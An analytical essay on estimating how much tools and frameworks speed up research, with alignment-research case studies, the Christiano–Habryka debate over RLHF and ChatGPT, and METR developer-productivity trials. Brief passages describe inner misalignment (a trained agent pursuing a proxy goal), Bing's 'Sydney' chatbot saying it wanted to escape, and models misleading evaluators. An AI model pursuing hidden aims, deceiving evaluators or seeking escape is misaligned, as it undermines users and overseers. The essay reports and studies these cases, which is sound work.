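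Niehans imagines that scientists overlook a third of all discoveries, including repeat discoveries, and that somebody later makes each overlooked one again. Out of 729 discoveries, this would produce 162 pairs and 54 triplets, close to the 179 pairs and 51 triplets that Merton and Elinor Barber had counted. Simonton's model of pure chance also fits the historical counts, so the match is only weak evidence for Niehans's explanation. But where Niehans is right, a second discovery is a sign that the first one had too few readers to speed anything up.

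### Ideas that arrive too early

Gregor Mendel worked out in 1865 that organisms inherit traits in discrete units. Other biologists reached the same result 35 years later. Almost nobody used Mendel's work in the meantime, so the speed-up was close to zero despite his long lead.

The molecular geneticist Gunther Stent offered a general explanation in *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (1972). He called a discovery premature if no series of simple logical steps connects its implications to generally accepted knowledge. In 1865 biologists knew of nothing in anatomy that corresponded to Mendel's units, but by 1900 they had watched chromosomes divide and had an idea of where the units might be.

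Stent's main example is Oswald Avery's 1944 proof that DNA carries hereditary information. Biologists discussed the finding widely, but many thought that DNA repeated the same four parts in the same order and so could not carry information. By 1950 Erwin Chargaff had shown that the composition of DNA differs between species, which undermined that objection. Even so, at a symposium that year on the first fifty years of genetics, only one of 20 essayists gave Avery more than a passing mention. When Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase published further evidence for DNA's role in 1952, geneticists accepted it almost immediately.

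This account, in which Avery was eight years early and changed little, is probably too harsh, because Chargaff later wrote that Avery's paper had led him to study DNA. An idea that most of a field can't use may still save years if it reaches the person who removes the obstacle to using it.

It is easy to add such a delay to the earlier calculation of a lead. If researchers begin to use a framework only after d years, it can save them time only from then until a substitute arrives or the deadline passes:

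useful lead = (e^(−hd) − e^(−hT)) / h

With a deadline T of five years, a framework that has a replacement rate h of 0.1 a year and saves the usual 20% of the work gives a lead of 3.9 years and a speed-up of 9.4 months if people use it at once. If they need two years to find a use for it, the useful lead is 2.1 years and the speed-up 5.1 months. With a three-year delay the speed-up is only 3.2 months, less than the 4.4 months from a tool that has five times the replacement rate but that people use from the first day.

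Stent believed that scientists could apply the test of prematurity to current ideas as well as old ones. His example was the claim that one animal could acquire another's memories by being injected with its tissue. Few neurophysiologists checked the experiments, and Stent thought this reasonable because nothing they knew about the brain could have explained a positive result. The scientists, historians and philosophers whose responses Ernest Hook collected in *Prematurity in Scientific Discovery* did not agree about the concept. Still, a funder can use it by asking what researchers would do differently next year if they accepted a proposed framework.

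### Tools that waited for an inventor

Some tools have had long leads too. Antonie van Leeuwenhoek kept the technique behind his microscope lenses secret, and other lensmakers took decades to match them. René Laennec invented the stethoscope only in 1816, although doctors had used sound in diagnosis since antiquity and his first version was a rolled-up sheet of paper. The chain-driven safety bicycle appeared in 1885, nearly four centuries after Leonardo da Vinci drew a similar chain.

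Some steps in developing a tool can be harder to replace than others. Biologists attach green fluorescent protein to other proteins to see where they go inside a cell. The protein came out of research into why a jellyfish glows, a question hardly anyone was studying. But once biologists wanted a visible marker, several laboratories tried the protein at about the same time.

Even a tool that people have wanted for decades may not be built as soon as it becomes feasible. *Timing Technology*, an essay on why it is so hard to profit from correct predictions about technology, points out that people foresaw virtual reality in the 1950s. Palmer Luckey, who founded the headset company Oculus, said that somebody could have built its Rift headset for a few thousand dollars in 2007 and for about $500 in 2008, but that nobody was paying attention. Oculus began taking orders in 2012. Luckey is not a neutral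 judge of how much his own role mattered, but the essay's many examples of failed predecessors do suggest that demand for a tool doesn't ensure that someone will build it at the right moment.

The gap between when something became possible and when somebody did it can roughly measure the replacement rate. If the rate is constant, a gap of g years suggests a rate of about 1/g per year. But a single gap is weak evidence. A four-year gap suggests a rate of 0.25 per year, yet it is compatible with anything from about 0.013 to 0.75 (a 90% range). With a five-year deadline, the expected lead would be 4.8 years at the lowest of these rates and 1.3 years at the highest. The gap also reflects the discoverer's own chance of success, so the rate for everyone else should be somewhat lower.

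### Four cases from alignment research

Two methods and two concepts, all from recent work on AI systems, allow a closer comparison.

Superposition is the hypothesis that a neural network can represent more features than it has dimensions by overlapping their representations, provided that only a few features are active at once. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate these features. It learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few components at a time, chosen from a very large set, in the hope that each component stands for one feature. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the hypothesis motivated the search for such methods, because older techniques can't find more directions than a model has dimensions.

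Elhage and colleagues published a detailed theory of superposition in September 2022. By December, Lee Sharkey and two co-authors had tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data. In September 2023 a team that included Sharkey reported results from using them on language models, and a team at Anthropic published its own results about three weeks later. If either team had worked on something else, the method would have been delayed by a few weeks at most.

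The technical parts had been available for years. Sparse coding dates from the 1990s, and OpenAI released GPT-2, an open language model, in 2019. A widely read argument for combining them appeared in 2022, which is good evidence that the framework determined when the work happened. The evidence is not conclusive, because Zeyu Yun and colleagues had already applied a closely related method to a language model in 2021.

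Activation steering means adding a list of numbers to a model's activations while it runs, to push its output towards, for example, honesty or a cheerful tone. Nobody did this in the two and a half years after OpenAI released the full GPT-2, but four groups then did versions of it within 17 months. Nishant Subramani and colleagues did so with GPT-2 in May 2022, and Alexander Turner's, Kenneth Li's and Andy Zou's groups followed in May, June and October 2023.

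Inner misalignment is the possibility that a trained model pursues an aim different from the one its training rewarded. The usual analogy is that evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet humans invented contraception. Evan Hubinger and four co-authors set out the problem in June 2019. The argument requires little more than that analogy and a basic grasp of machine learning, so someone could have made it many years earlier. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano had already discussed a similar danger, which they called "optimization daemons", but they belonged to the same small community as Hubinger, and the 2019 paper built on their work.

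Others soon used the concept. In 2021 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program to collect a coin at the right end of a video-game level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the program often ignored it and ran to the right. Carlsmith's 2023 analysis, which influenced how Sheshadri and colleagues trained their test models, also draws on Hubinger's paper.

| | Prerequisites in place | First clear version | Nearest parallel |
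|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders for language models | 2019, or 2022 if the theory was necessary | September 2023 | October 2023, and a related method in 2021 |
| Activation steering | 2019 | May 2022 | May, June and October 2023 |
| Superposition | between about 2006 and 2017 | September 2022 | 2016, for word vectors |
| Inner misalignment | by 2012 at the latest | June 2019 | about 2016, in the same community |

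The table appears to support the claim, since both methods had full substitutes within about a year and the concepts had only partial ones. But it covers only four famous cases, and the entries for the two concepts involve much more judgement. Superposition, for instance, draws on the mathematics of recovering a signal from few measurements, which matured around 2006, and on the observation, made in artificial networks from about 2015, that single neurons respond to several unrelated things.

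The theory of superposition's contribution is also uncertain. Sharkey and colleagues consider it unclear whether the hypothesis is fundamentally valid or merely useful. When researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million components, the model did about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. If the theory drew effort away from better methods, its speed-up is smaller than its influence suggests and could even be negative. A long lead would then be more harmful, because a better idea would take longer to displace the theory.

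### When two ideas count as the same

It is fairly easy to tell whether a method existed by a certain date, since somebody had either run it on a language model by then or had not. Frameworks are less clearly defined, so people can nearly always find a precursor if they want one to look replaceable, or a difference if they want it to look unique.

Superposition could date from 2022, when Elhage and colleagues published their theory, or from 2020, when Chris Olah and colleagues used the word for the same phenomenon in image models. In 2016, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues argued that a word's several meanings are added together in its vector, and used sparse coding to separate them. Sharkey and colleagues trace the more general idea, that a network's representations needn't line up with single neurons, to Geoffrey Hinton in 1981.

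Historians also have trouble deciding whether different people discovered the same thing. Bowler and Morus ask this about the discoverers of energy conservation, who described their findings differently and began to use the word "energy" only late in the story. Sadi Carnot, whose theory of engines is central to that story, argued in print that an engine does work by moving heat from a hot body to a cold one without using up any of the heat.

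In economics, Niehans calls John Muth's 1961 theory of rational expectations perhaps the most remarkable singleton of modern times. Muth had presented an early version at a meeting in Washington in December 1959, where Edwin Mills presented a competing approach called implicit expectations. Whether Muth's theory is a singleton depends on how much the difference between the two approaches matters.

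Don Patinkin tried to make such judgements more rigorous by comparing only the "central message" of each work. By that test, neither Michał Kalecki nor the economists of the Stockholm School had anticipated Keynes's *General Theory*. *Keynes's German Contenders 1932-1944* objects that the test is too narrow, because it excludes German economists who had developed and applied similar theories before Keynes's book appeared. Their central message differed from his, but the difference might not have mattered to a government that wanted to reduce unemployment.

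The practical question is better for estimating a speed-up. A parallel version is an adequate substitute if it would have let a particular group take the same next step. For example, Stent thought that without James Watson and Francis Crick, scientists would have worked out the structure of the DNA double helix piecemeal over months or years, with one proposing two strands, another the bonds between them and a third the pairing of the bases. A biologist who needed only the base pairs would have lost less time than one who needed the complete structure.

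Publication also biases the comparison. A second library gets released and counts as a parallel, but someone who independently arrives at an already published framework usually finds the original paper, cites it and writes about something else. Tools would therefore show more duplicates than frameworks even if both were equally replaceable.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test would select tools and frameworks without regard to their later fame, for example by taking every one that applicants proposed to one funder in a given year. For each, the testers would name a downstream result and, before looking for parallel work, write down what a substitute would have to provide to make that result possible. They would record when the prerequisites were in place, when the work first appeared and when somebody first used it. Judges would then compare descriptions of possible parallels with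 the names and dates removed, applying the same standard to tools and frameworks. The search would have to cover drafts, talks and rejected applications, where evidence of abandoned rivals is most likely to be found.

If the replacement rates were 0.5 a year for tools and 0.1 for frameworks, then 92% of tools and 39% of frameworks would have a parallel within five years, and about ten of each would probably be enough to show the difference. If the rate for frameworks were 0.3 instead, the test would need about a hundred of each.

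Those numbers assume that rivals keep working for five years without learning of the original, which doesn't happen in a field that posts its papers online. The testers could count only parallel projects already well under way when the original appeared, perhaps those that would have finished within six months. Even with the fivefold difference in rates, only 22% of tools and 5% of frameworks would have such a parallel, and the test would need about 60 of each. AI safety has certainly produced 60 tools, but it may not yet have 60 frameworks that anyone else has used.

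## A worked dispute: how much RLHF research changed the timetable

Sparse autoencoders and activation steering both had substitutes within about a year. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has far more money at stake, and people still disagree about how soon a substitute would have come. In RLHF, developers ask people to compare a model's outputs, train a second model to predict which ones people prefer, and then train the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly. Safety researchers did much of the early work, and companies later used the method in commercial chatbots. RLHF may therefore have sped up both research on controlling AI and the arrival of AI that is hard to control.

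In January 2023 Paul Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. Both gave numbers, so readers can see where their estimates differ.

### Why Christiano worked on it

Christiano thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to train it to take actions that people rated highly. He expected simple versions to run into problems, because people can't always judge an action's consequences, and a system might behave well until it could do serious harm too quickly for anyone to react.

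Christiano had long been interested in more ambitious methods that might deal with these problems. One is debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge an answer. Another is iterated amplification, in which people use AI assistants to evaluate work they couldn't evaluate alone. Like RLHF, these methods require a model to learn from a limited number of expensive judgements. Before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers he talked to thought even basic RLHF was impractical, so they weren't interested in its deeper problems. RLHF was therefore enabling research, and a working version of debate would have been a downstream result.

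Christiano joined OpenAI in 2017 and hoped to have RLHF working on language models by mid-2018 and a prototype of amplification by the end of that year. Both took about 2.5 times as long as he had hoped. Geoffrey Irving started a team whose eventual aim was debate, and it finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019.

### Days against billions of dollars

Habryka objected that ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. He attributed most of this effect to RLHF, which he considered the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

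Christiano gave his own estimate in a footnote that he added long after the original post, partly in response to Habryka. He "would wildly guess" that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 accelerated AI progress during that period by a few tenths of a percent, and perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer. The number of days follows from the percentage, since 0.3% of four years is 4.4 days. The estimate also includes his work on training early language models, and Christiano thought there was a stronger case that safety researchers had done harm by training language models than by developing RLHF.

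These two estimates are hard to compare because Christiano's covers one person's work and is in days, while Habryka's covers a product and is in dollars.

### Money moved forward in time

Christiano thought that the $10 billion figure didn't account for replaceability. In his view, ChatGPT caused a sensation because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He expected that people would have noticed anyway, probably by the time OpenAI released GPT-4. He suggested asking how much investment had happened sooner, and how much sooner.

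GPT-4 came out in March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT. Suppose ChatGPT raised investment by $10 billion a year and GPT-4 would have had the same effect on its own. In that case, ChatGPT added only three and a half months of extra investment, or about $2.9 billion.

Part of the disagreement was a misunderstanding about total AI investment. Habryka guessed that it would be $200 billion to $500 billion worldwide in 2023, with about $100 billion going to new companies and the rest spent inside firms such as Google and Microsoft. Christiano had a narrower total in mind. Once he saw that Habryka meant a rise of 2% to 5%, he was "probably happy to agree".

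Another commenter thought the total was far too high. If each of four big companies invested $50 billion, each would be paying for about 55,000 people and their equipment, though their entire workforces were only 100,000 to 200,000. The commenter guessed $50 billion for the big companies combined. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for new companies gives a total of $150 billion, which an extra $10 billion would raise by nearly 7%. With a smaller total, the $10 billion estimate is harder to believe, but the effect would be more important if the estimate is right.

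Christiano then guessed that raising total investment by 2% to 5% would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever people can) one to two weeks closer, or less than one week if the rise lasted a single year. If progress were proportional to spending, a single year's rise would save 1 to 2.6 weeks. His lower figure makes sense if extra money brings diminishing returns or if skilled people are scarce. He estimated that the ChatGPT release as a whole brought AGI one to four weeks closer.

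Habryka's estimate was 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the money that ChatGPT attracted was aimed more directly at AGI than most AI investment, and so sped up AGI perhaps three to five times as much per dollar. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks, which accounts for much of the gap. Habryka also saw a small chance that the race between Google and Microsoft had made a much bigger difference, and believed that the new money would add to other AI investment rather than crowd it out.

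| What the figure covers | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's work at OpenAI, 2017 to 2020 | a few days | – |
| Extra investment because of ChatGPT | $10 billion is acceptable as 2% to 5% of a broad total | about $10 billion |
| How much sooner AGI arrives because of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |
| Share of ChatGPT's effect that was due to RLHF | very little | at least half |
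| Implied effect of RLHF through ChatGPT | close to zero | at least 4 to 8 weeks |

The last row follows from the two above it. Even if Christiano and Habryka had agreed about ChatGPT, they would still have disagreed about RLHF, because they disagreed about what OpenAI could have used instead.

### Whether supervised tuning was good enough

The obvious substitute for RLHF was supervised tuning, in which developers train a model to imitate examples of good answers. Christiano thought that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it this way on good dialogues. Habryka thought that good examples would have been much harder to produce, and that RLHF gave developers finer control, especially over offensive or controversial answers. He considered such answers the biggest problem with earlier chatbots, whereas Christiano thought the main problem was that the underlying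 models were weak.

Two of OpenAI's models allow a rough comparison of RLHF with supervised tuning. OpenAI tuned text-davinci-002 with supervised learning on the outputs that reviewers rated highest, and text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Christiano had seen side-by-side comparisons that showed a real but modest difference. A commenter who had used OpenAI's models most days for a year had noticed a big improvement from the original GPT-3 to 002 and a much less clear one from 002 to 003. But 002 also had a newer underlying model than GPT-3, so supervised tuning can't explain all of the big improvement. OpenAI may also have changed other things in 003.

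Average quality may also be the wrong measure. One commenter guessed that RLHF helped only modestly with producing good answers but more with avoiding bad ones, and that companies decide whether to release a product largely by how bad its worst answers are.

The substitute, tuning a model on its own highest-rated outputs, also uses human feedback, and some researchers count it as a kind of RLHF. If the idea came out of RLHF research, a world without that research would have lacked part of the substitute too.

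Better evidence came in May 2024, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT. Patel asked whether anybody could have made it by tuning an OpenAI model themselves. Schulman thought a single round of tuning on human-written answers wouldn't have been enough, because a model can't fit such answers perfectly. With several rounds, in which people edited the model's outputs and the developers trained it on the edits, he said "you could have gotten pretty close", though it would have been "non-trivial". Schulman also gave much of the credit to the chat format. The task of completing a text helpfully had confused both the raters and the model, but most people had an intuitive sense of how a helpful robot should behave.

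This supports Christiano's view that a substitute was possible, but it is weak evidence about how long one would have taken. With a delay of only a few months, a comparable chatbot would have come out at about the same time as GPT-4. The interview also supports Christiano's claim that RLHF would become more important over time. By the time of the interview, the newest version of GPT-4 was rated about 100 points above the original in chatbot comparisons, which means that users would prefer its answer about 64% of the time. Schulman attributed most of the gain to post-training, the stage of development that includes RLHF.

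RLHF Book's 2026 lecture *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* describes ChatGPT as the point when RLHF made models even easier to use, with more conversational answers and a more helpful style. That fits Habryka's view that RLHF mattered to the product. But the lecture doesn't compare RLHF with several careful rounds of supervised tuning, the comparison the dispute depends on.

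### What Bing's chatbot showed

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. Fortune (2023) describes a conversation in which the chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that its real name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it was in love with him. Habryka took this as new evidence. Others had guessed that Microsoft had used supervised tuning without RLHF, and if so, the next best method had produced a chatbot he called "economically unviable". He predicted that Microsoft would have to fix it with RLHF.

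A commenter replied that Microsoft had done the tuning badly, since Sydney often repeated itself while text-davinci-002 and an early version of Google's LaMDA, both without RLHF, did not. Habryka thought this was possible but unlikely, and offered to bet that more supervised tuning would still leave failures much worse than ChatGPT's.

Later reports fit the guess that Microsoft had skipped a step. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*, OpenAI had advised against putting GPT-4 into Bing without further training, but this doesn't show that the missing training was RLHF. An article in Communications of the ACM lists other explanations, including that Microsoft applied an existing RLHF system to a newer model and it failed. In that case, Bing would be evidence that RLHF was unreliable rather than indispensable.

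Schulman's account further weakens Habryka's argument. OpenAI tuned the first versions of GPT-4 with the reinforcement learning methods it already used to train models to follow instructions, but these versions still sometimes produced "pretty unhinged outputs". So some of Sydney's behaviour may have come from applying an immature process to a new and more powerful model. Bing's chatbot also read live search results, which ChatGPT did not.

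Habryka's prediction partly came true. In March 2023 Mikhail Parakhin, who was in charge of the release at Microsoft, said that Bing's new conversation modes used different prompts and differently tuned models, including some with RLHF. But Microsoft had already limited the length of conversations and kept the chatbot online, so it was still viable. Because Microsoft changed several things at once, nobody can say how much of the improvement RLHF caused.

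Still, without RLHF, companies in a hurry would have built the chatbots that reached the public, and some might have behaved more like Bing's Sydney than like chatbots made with Schulman's careful alternative.

### Whether other teams were independent

Christiano was confident that somebody would have developed RLHF. He pointed out that Schulman, whose team had built ChatGPT, was already an expert in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models because of GPT-3's success. Christiano expected Schulman would have done "this or something else equally good" anyway.

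Habryka didn't accept Schulman as an independent case, because Schulman was partly motivated by safety and might have listened to the argument that RLHF would speed up commercial AI. Anthropic was the only other company with a comparable RLHF system, and many of its staff came from OpenAI. DeepMind is not an independent case either, because Irving moved there after starting OpenAI's language model work.

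In 2024 Schulman confirmed that GPT-3 had changed his direction. He had started working on chat after a project on answering questions using web browsing, because people naturally want to ask follow-up questions. Google had also built chatbots, though more for entertainment than for practical tasks. The idea of a chat assistant therefore looks highly replaceable. It is harder to say the same of RLHF, because Schulman worked at the company where Christiano and Irving had already developed it.

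Later adoption of RLHF by other companies can't settle the matter, because by then they had all seen ChatGPT. The timing of ChatGPT's release is slightly more informative. Habryka argued that nobody else had used the opportunity between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He put that gap at a year and a half, but it was about two and a half years, which would suggest a replacement rate of about 0.4 a year. However, Christiano thought the underlying model had improved a great deal over that period, and according to Schulman the model behind ChatGPT finished training only in early 2022. If a chatbot of that quality needed a model that good, rivals had less than a year to build one, and their failure to do so is only weak evidence that replacement would have been slow.

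### Effects that add up to more than the total

Christiano also doubted the $10 billion figure because too many other factors could be given as much credit, including the existence of OpenAI, the decisions of Google's leaders, and Microsoft's willingness to invest. He argued that if each were credited on Habryka's scale, the effects would add up to far more than the actual variation in AI investment.

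He later pointed out a flaw in this argument. When independent causes push a total up or down, the variance of the total is the sum of their variances (the squares of their typical effects). Suppose AI investment typically varies by $100 billion. A hundred independent causes, each typically moving it $10 billion up or down, would account for all of that variation, because 100 × 10² equals 100². The sizes of the effects add up to $1,000 billion, but the ups and downs mostly cancel out.

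Habryka had made a related mistake when defending his figure. He had guessed that new products accounted for $50 billion to $125 billion of the variation in investment, which made ChatGPT's $10 billion 8% to 20% of it. If those figures are typical variations, ChatGPT's share of the variance is only 0.6% to 4%. He accepted the correction, and it makes the $10 billion look less excessive.

Counterfactual effects can add up to more than the total even without any randomness, as they did for the donors Alice and Bob. One commenter suggested that the extra investment might have required both RLHF and ambitious leaders at Google. In that case, the counterfactual effect of each would be the whole investment, though Shapley values would split the credit. The adding-up objection therefore doesn't refute Habryka's estimate, but the reply to it doesn't show that the estimate is right.

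### How much sooner safety research arrived

The estimates in weeks cover only the possible harm, and neither side gave a comparable figure for the benefit. Replaceability reduces the benefit as well as the harm. One commenter argued that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm. Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters, and that any harm still has to be weighed against the benefit.

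Habryka noticed a tension in the case for RLHF. Some of its defenders had told him that the work was valuable for safety because it was unlikely to happen without them, but now the defence was that companies would have done it anyway. Christiano replied that his team worked on RLHF before it mattered commercially, and that others would have got to it once it did.

Both claims can be true. Suppose that without OpenAI's safety researchers, someone else would have made RLHF work on language models in early 2022 instead of 2019. Then the OpenAI team's work gave safety researchers about three extra years with the method, but sped up ChatGPT little, if at all.

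Safety researchers may not have been able to make much use of those three years. Christiano had expected debate, and methods that break a task into smaller ones, to give interesting results with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3. He underestimated the size needed by about two orders of magnitude. He conceded that most of the follow-up work didn't go well with GPT-3 and seemed to start working only with later models. The argument against his impact that he found most compelling was that he could have worked on approaches suited to small models while waiting for others to develop RLHF.

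The earlier formula for ideas that arrive too early can be applied here, again with a five-year deadline and a saving of 20% of the work. If nobody could use RLHF for debate in the first three years, the expected speed-up is about three weeks at a replacement rate of 0.5 a year, compared with the 3.2 months calculated earlier for a rate of 0.1. The inputs come from an invented example, but they show that a long lead could have brought debate forward by only about as much as Christiano and Habryka thought ChatGPT had brought AGI forward. These two effects don't simply cancel out, because faster AI progress leaves less time for all safety research, while RLHF helps only the methods that build on it.

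Some of the benefits of RLHF research didn't depend on large models. Christiano argued that much of the earlier alignment research was necessary only if learning from human judgements required an impractical number of them, so finding that a practical number was enough could redirect people to more important problems. Building RLHF also gave researchers practice in turning theory into working systems, and made it easier to produce realistic examples of a model misleading its evaluators. These benefits are hard to measure in weeks because they change which problems people work on as well as when they solve them.

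How much a lost week matters also depends on when it is lost. Christiano thought that most effective safety work would happen once researchers had systems close to being dangerous. If so, reaching the ChatGPT stage a week early does little harm, because few people were doing useful safety work at that stage. It might help by alerting people sooner. He also thought that holding back RLHF would have led people to underestimate AI for longer and then invest more abruptly. Habryka was more worried about how many companies had joined the race, and thought that regulating AI would be much harder with Microsoft and Google both committed. That harm would last into the period when Christiano expected the most useful safety work to happen, and an estimate in weeks of AI progress leaves it out.

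## How speed-ups are guessed, and how far the guesses miss

Christiano called his estimate for RLHF a wild guess. Most speed-up figures also start as guesses, made when someone asks a tool's user how long the work would have taken without it. In 2026 OpenAI asked this question of academic scientists with free access to ChatGPT. According to 凤凰网's *科学家拿AI干什么* (2026), a Chinese news report on the survey, the 251 respondents thought they worked about 1.9 times as efficiently with AI, at the same quality.

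A scientist asked how much AI speeds up their work has to decide which work to consider, since without AI they might have spent the month on something else. They also have to imagine how well they would work without it after a year of relying on it. Finally, they have to decide whether "without" means having no AI at all or only lacking a particular tool. If ChatGPT had never existed, many scientists would have used another company's model, so a speed-up estimated against having no AI overstates what ChatGPT itself contributed.

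OpenAI's survey also asked respondents to imagine an important discovery in their field that would take ten years without AI, and 97.6% expected AI to bring it sooner. As EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) notes, these answers are expectations and don't show that AI has sped anything up.

### The METR trial

The best test of such guesses is a randomised trial by METR. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each programmer listed jobs the project needed, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each job. They completed 246 jobs, averaging two hours each.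 When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

The programmers had to define each job before the coin flip. Otherwise AI might have led them to write longer code or split one job into several, which would have raised their measured output even though they got no more done.

| | Change in time per job with AI |
|---|---|
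| Programmers' forecast | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Forecast by 34 economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 38% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

A job that took 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but the programmers believed afterwards that it had taken 80. They had predicted nearly the same speed-up before starting. The outside experts were further off, even though they had read a detailed description of the trial and would be paid for accuracy.

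The programmers were much better at predicting which jobs would take longer than at predicting how AI would affect the time. The correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.64 for jobs with AI and 0.59 for jobs without. One plausible reason is that programmers find out how long each job took but never see the same job done both with and without AI, so they get no practice at estimating the difference.

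Screen recordings show that with AI, the programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken this for taking less time, though Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence on this.

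### What has changed since

AI coding tools have improved a lot since early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about today's tools. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of whom had been in the first. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less. Both results are compatible with no effect, since the 95% intervals run from 38% less to 9% more for the returning programmers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

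METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. More programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part left out some jobs for the same reason. One avoided submitting jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the jobs that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off.

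*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to correct for the missing programmers and jobs by assuming high speed-ups for them, and gets an overall speed-up of about 20%. Its author presents this figure as a test of the selection problem, not a best guess.

Between February and April 2026, METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics and company founders, about what they gained from AI. They reported a median speed-up of three times on their tasks. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording.

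METR's own staff reported the lowest value gains of any group. Knowing about the first trial may have made them more accurate or too cautious. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It found public work by only two of them and judged that both had overstated their gains.

Respondents remembered a value gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, during the first trial. The programmers in that trial thought AI had made them about 1.25 times as fast, although it had slowed them down. Most of the survey's respondents were different people with different jobs, so their memories could still be right, but the similarity is a reason to treat those memories with caution.

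In November, OpenAI reported that its AI agents completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). Some of the rise may have come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. Success also varied greatly between tasks, which a single speed-up figure would hide. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents failed at 75% of the coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

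OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up for three months of access to the best agents. The median answer was 40%. If the other 60% could do the whole team's work, the agents would make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This is close to the value gains in METR's survey and well below the threefold gain in speed. The trade was hypothetical, but it made respondents weigh the agents against something they valued.

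### Speed gain and value gain

People can answer the usual question correctly and still give a misleading figure. METR (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing documents and code changes. Suppose a document takes one hour with or without AI, while a code change takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The value of the day's work is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of code changes, so the most valuable day includes some of each.

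To get the most value, the engineer spends half the day on each kind of work, with or without AI. Without AI, that produces 4 documents and 0.8 code changes. With AI, it produces 4 of each. There are then three ways to express the gain:

| Measure | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed for the old day's work | 8 hours without AI, 4.8 with it | 1.7 times |
| Value of a day's work | √(4 × 0.8) without AI, √(4 × 4) with it | 2.2 times |
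| Time needed for the new day's work | 24 hours without AI, 8 with it | 3 times |

An engineer is right to say that today's work would have taken three days without AI. But the work is only 2.2 times as valuable as a day's work without AI, because the engineer would not have written so many code changes without it.

METR shows that the value gain always falls between the other two measures if people divide their time well and know how much AI speeds up each task. The METR trial is a reason to doubt that people know how much AI speeds them up.

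METR calls work that people do only because a tool has made it quick "Cadillac tasks". Suppose a researcher spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and AI doesn't help with the rest. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9 weeks, but if nobody needed the website, it is hardly more valuable than a week's work without AI.

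A similar gap appears at Anthropic, whose staff produced eight times as much code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated that if researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, this would give about √8, or 2.8, times as much research output per person. If computing power matters nearly as much as labour, the company's overall progress would be only about 1.8 times as fast. Kwa notes that other METR staff disagree with the assumptions. Both figures would be lower if some of the code is longer than it needs to be or barely useful.

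In a survey that March, the median respondent at Anthropic reported producing four times as much output. A month later, the company estimated that its overall progress had sped up by well under a factor of two. The figures are compatible because they measure different things, but a funder who used the fourfold figure as the speed-up in overall progress would more than double the company's estimate.

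### Where the errors come from

People's most recent work shapes their guesses about speed-ups. In *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, an interpretability researcher guessed that better tooling alone could make the team's research three to five times as fast. Two months later the researcher cut this to between 1.5 and 2 times, because the team had moved from toy models, where experiments took under an hour and gave fairly clear results, to real models, with longer runs and murkier results. The researcher still thought the first figure was right for the earlier work, but had generalised too far from it.

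People can also misjudge how they work. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two years of activity logs from 800 developers with a survey of 62 professionals. In the logs, developers who used AI wrote and deleted much more code and switched between programs more often. The survey respondents reported higher productivity but little other change in how they worked. The logs and the survey covered different people, which weakens the comparison.

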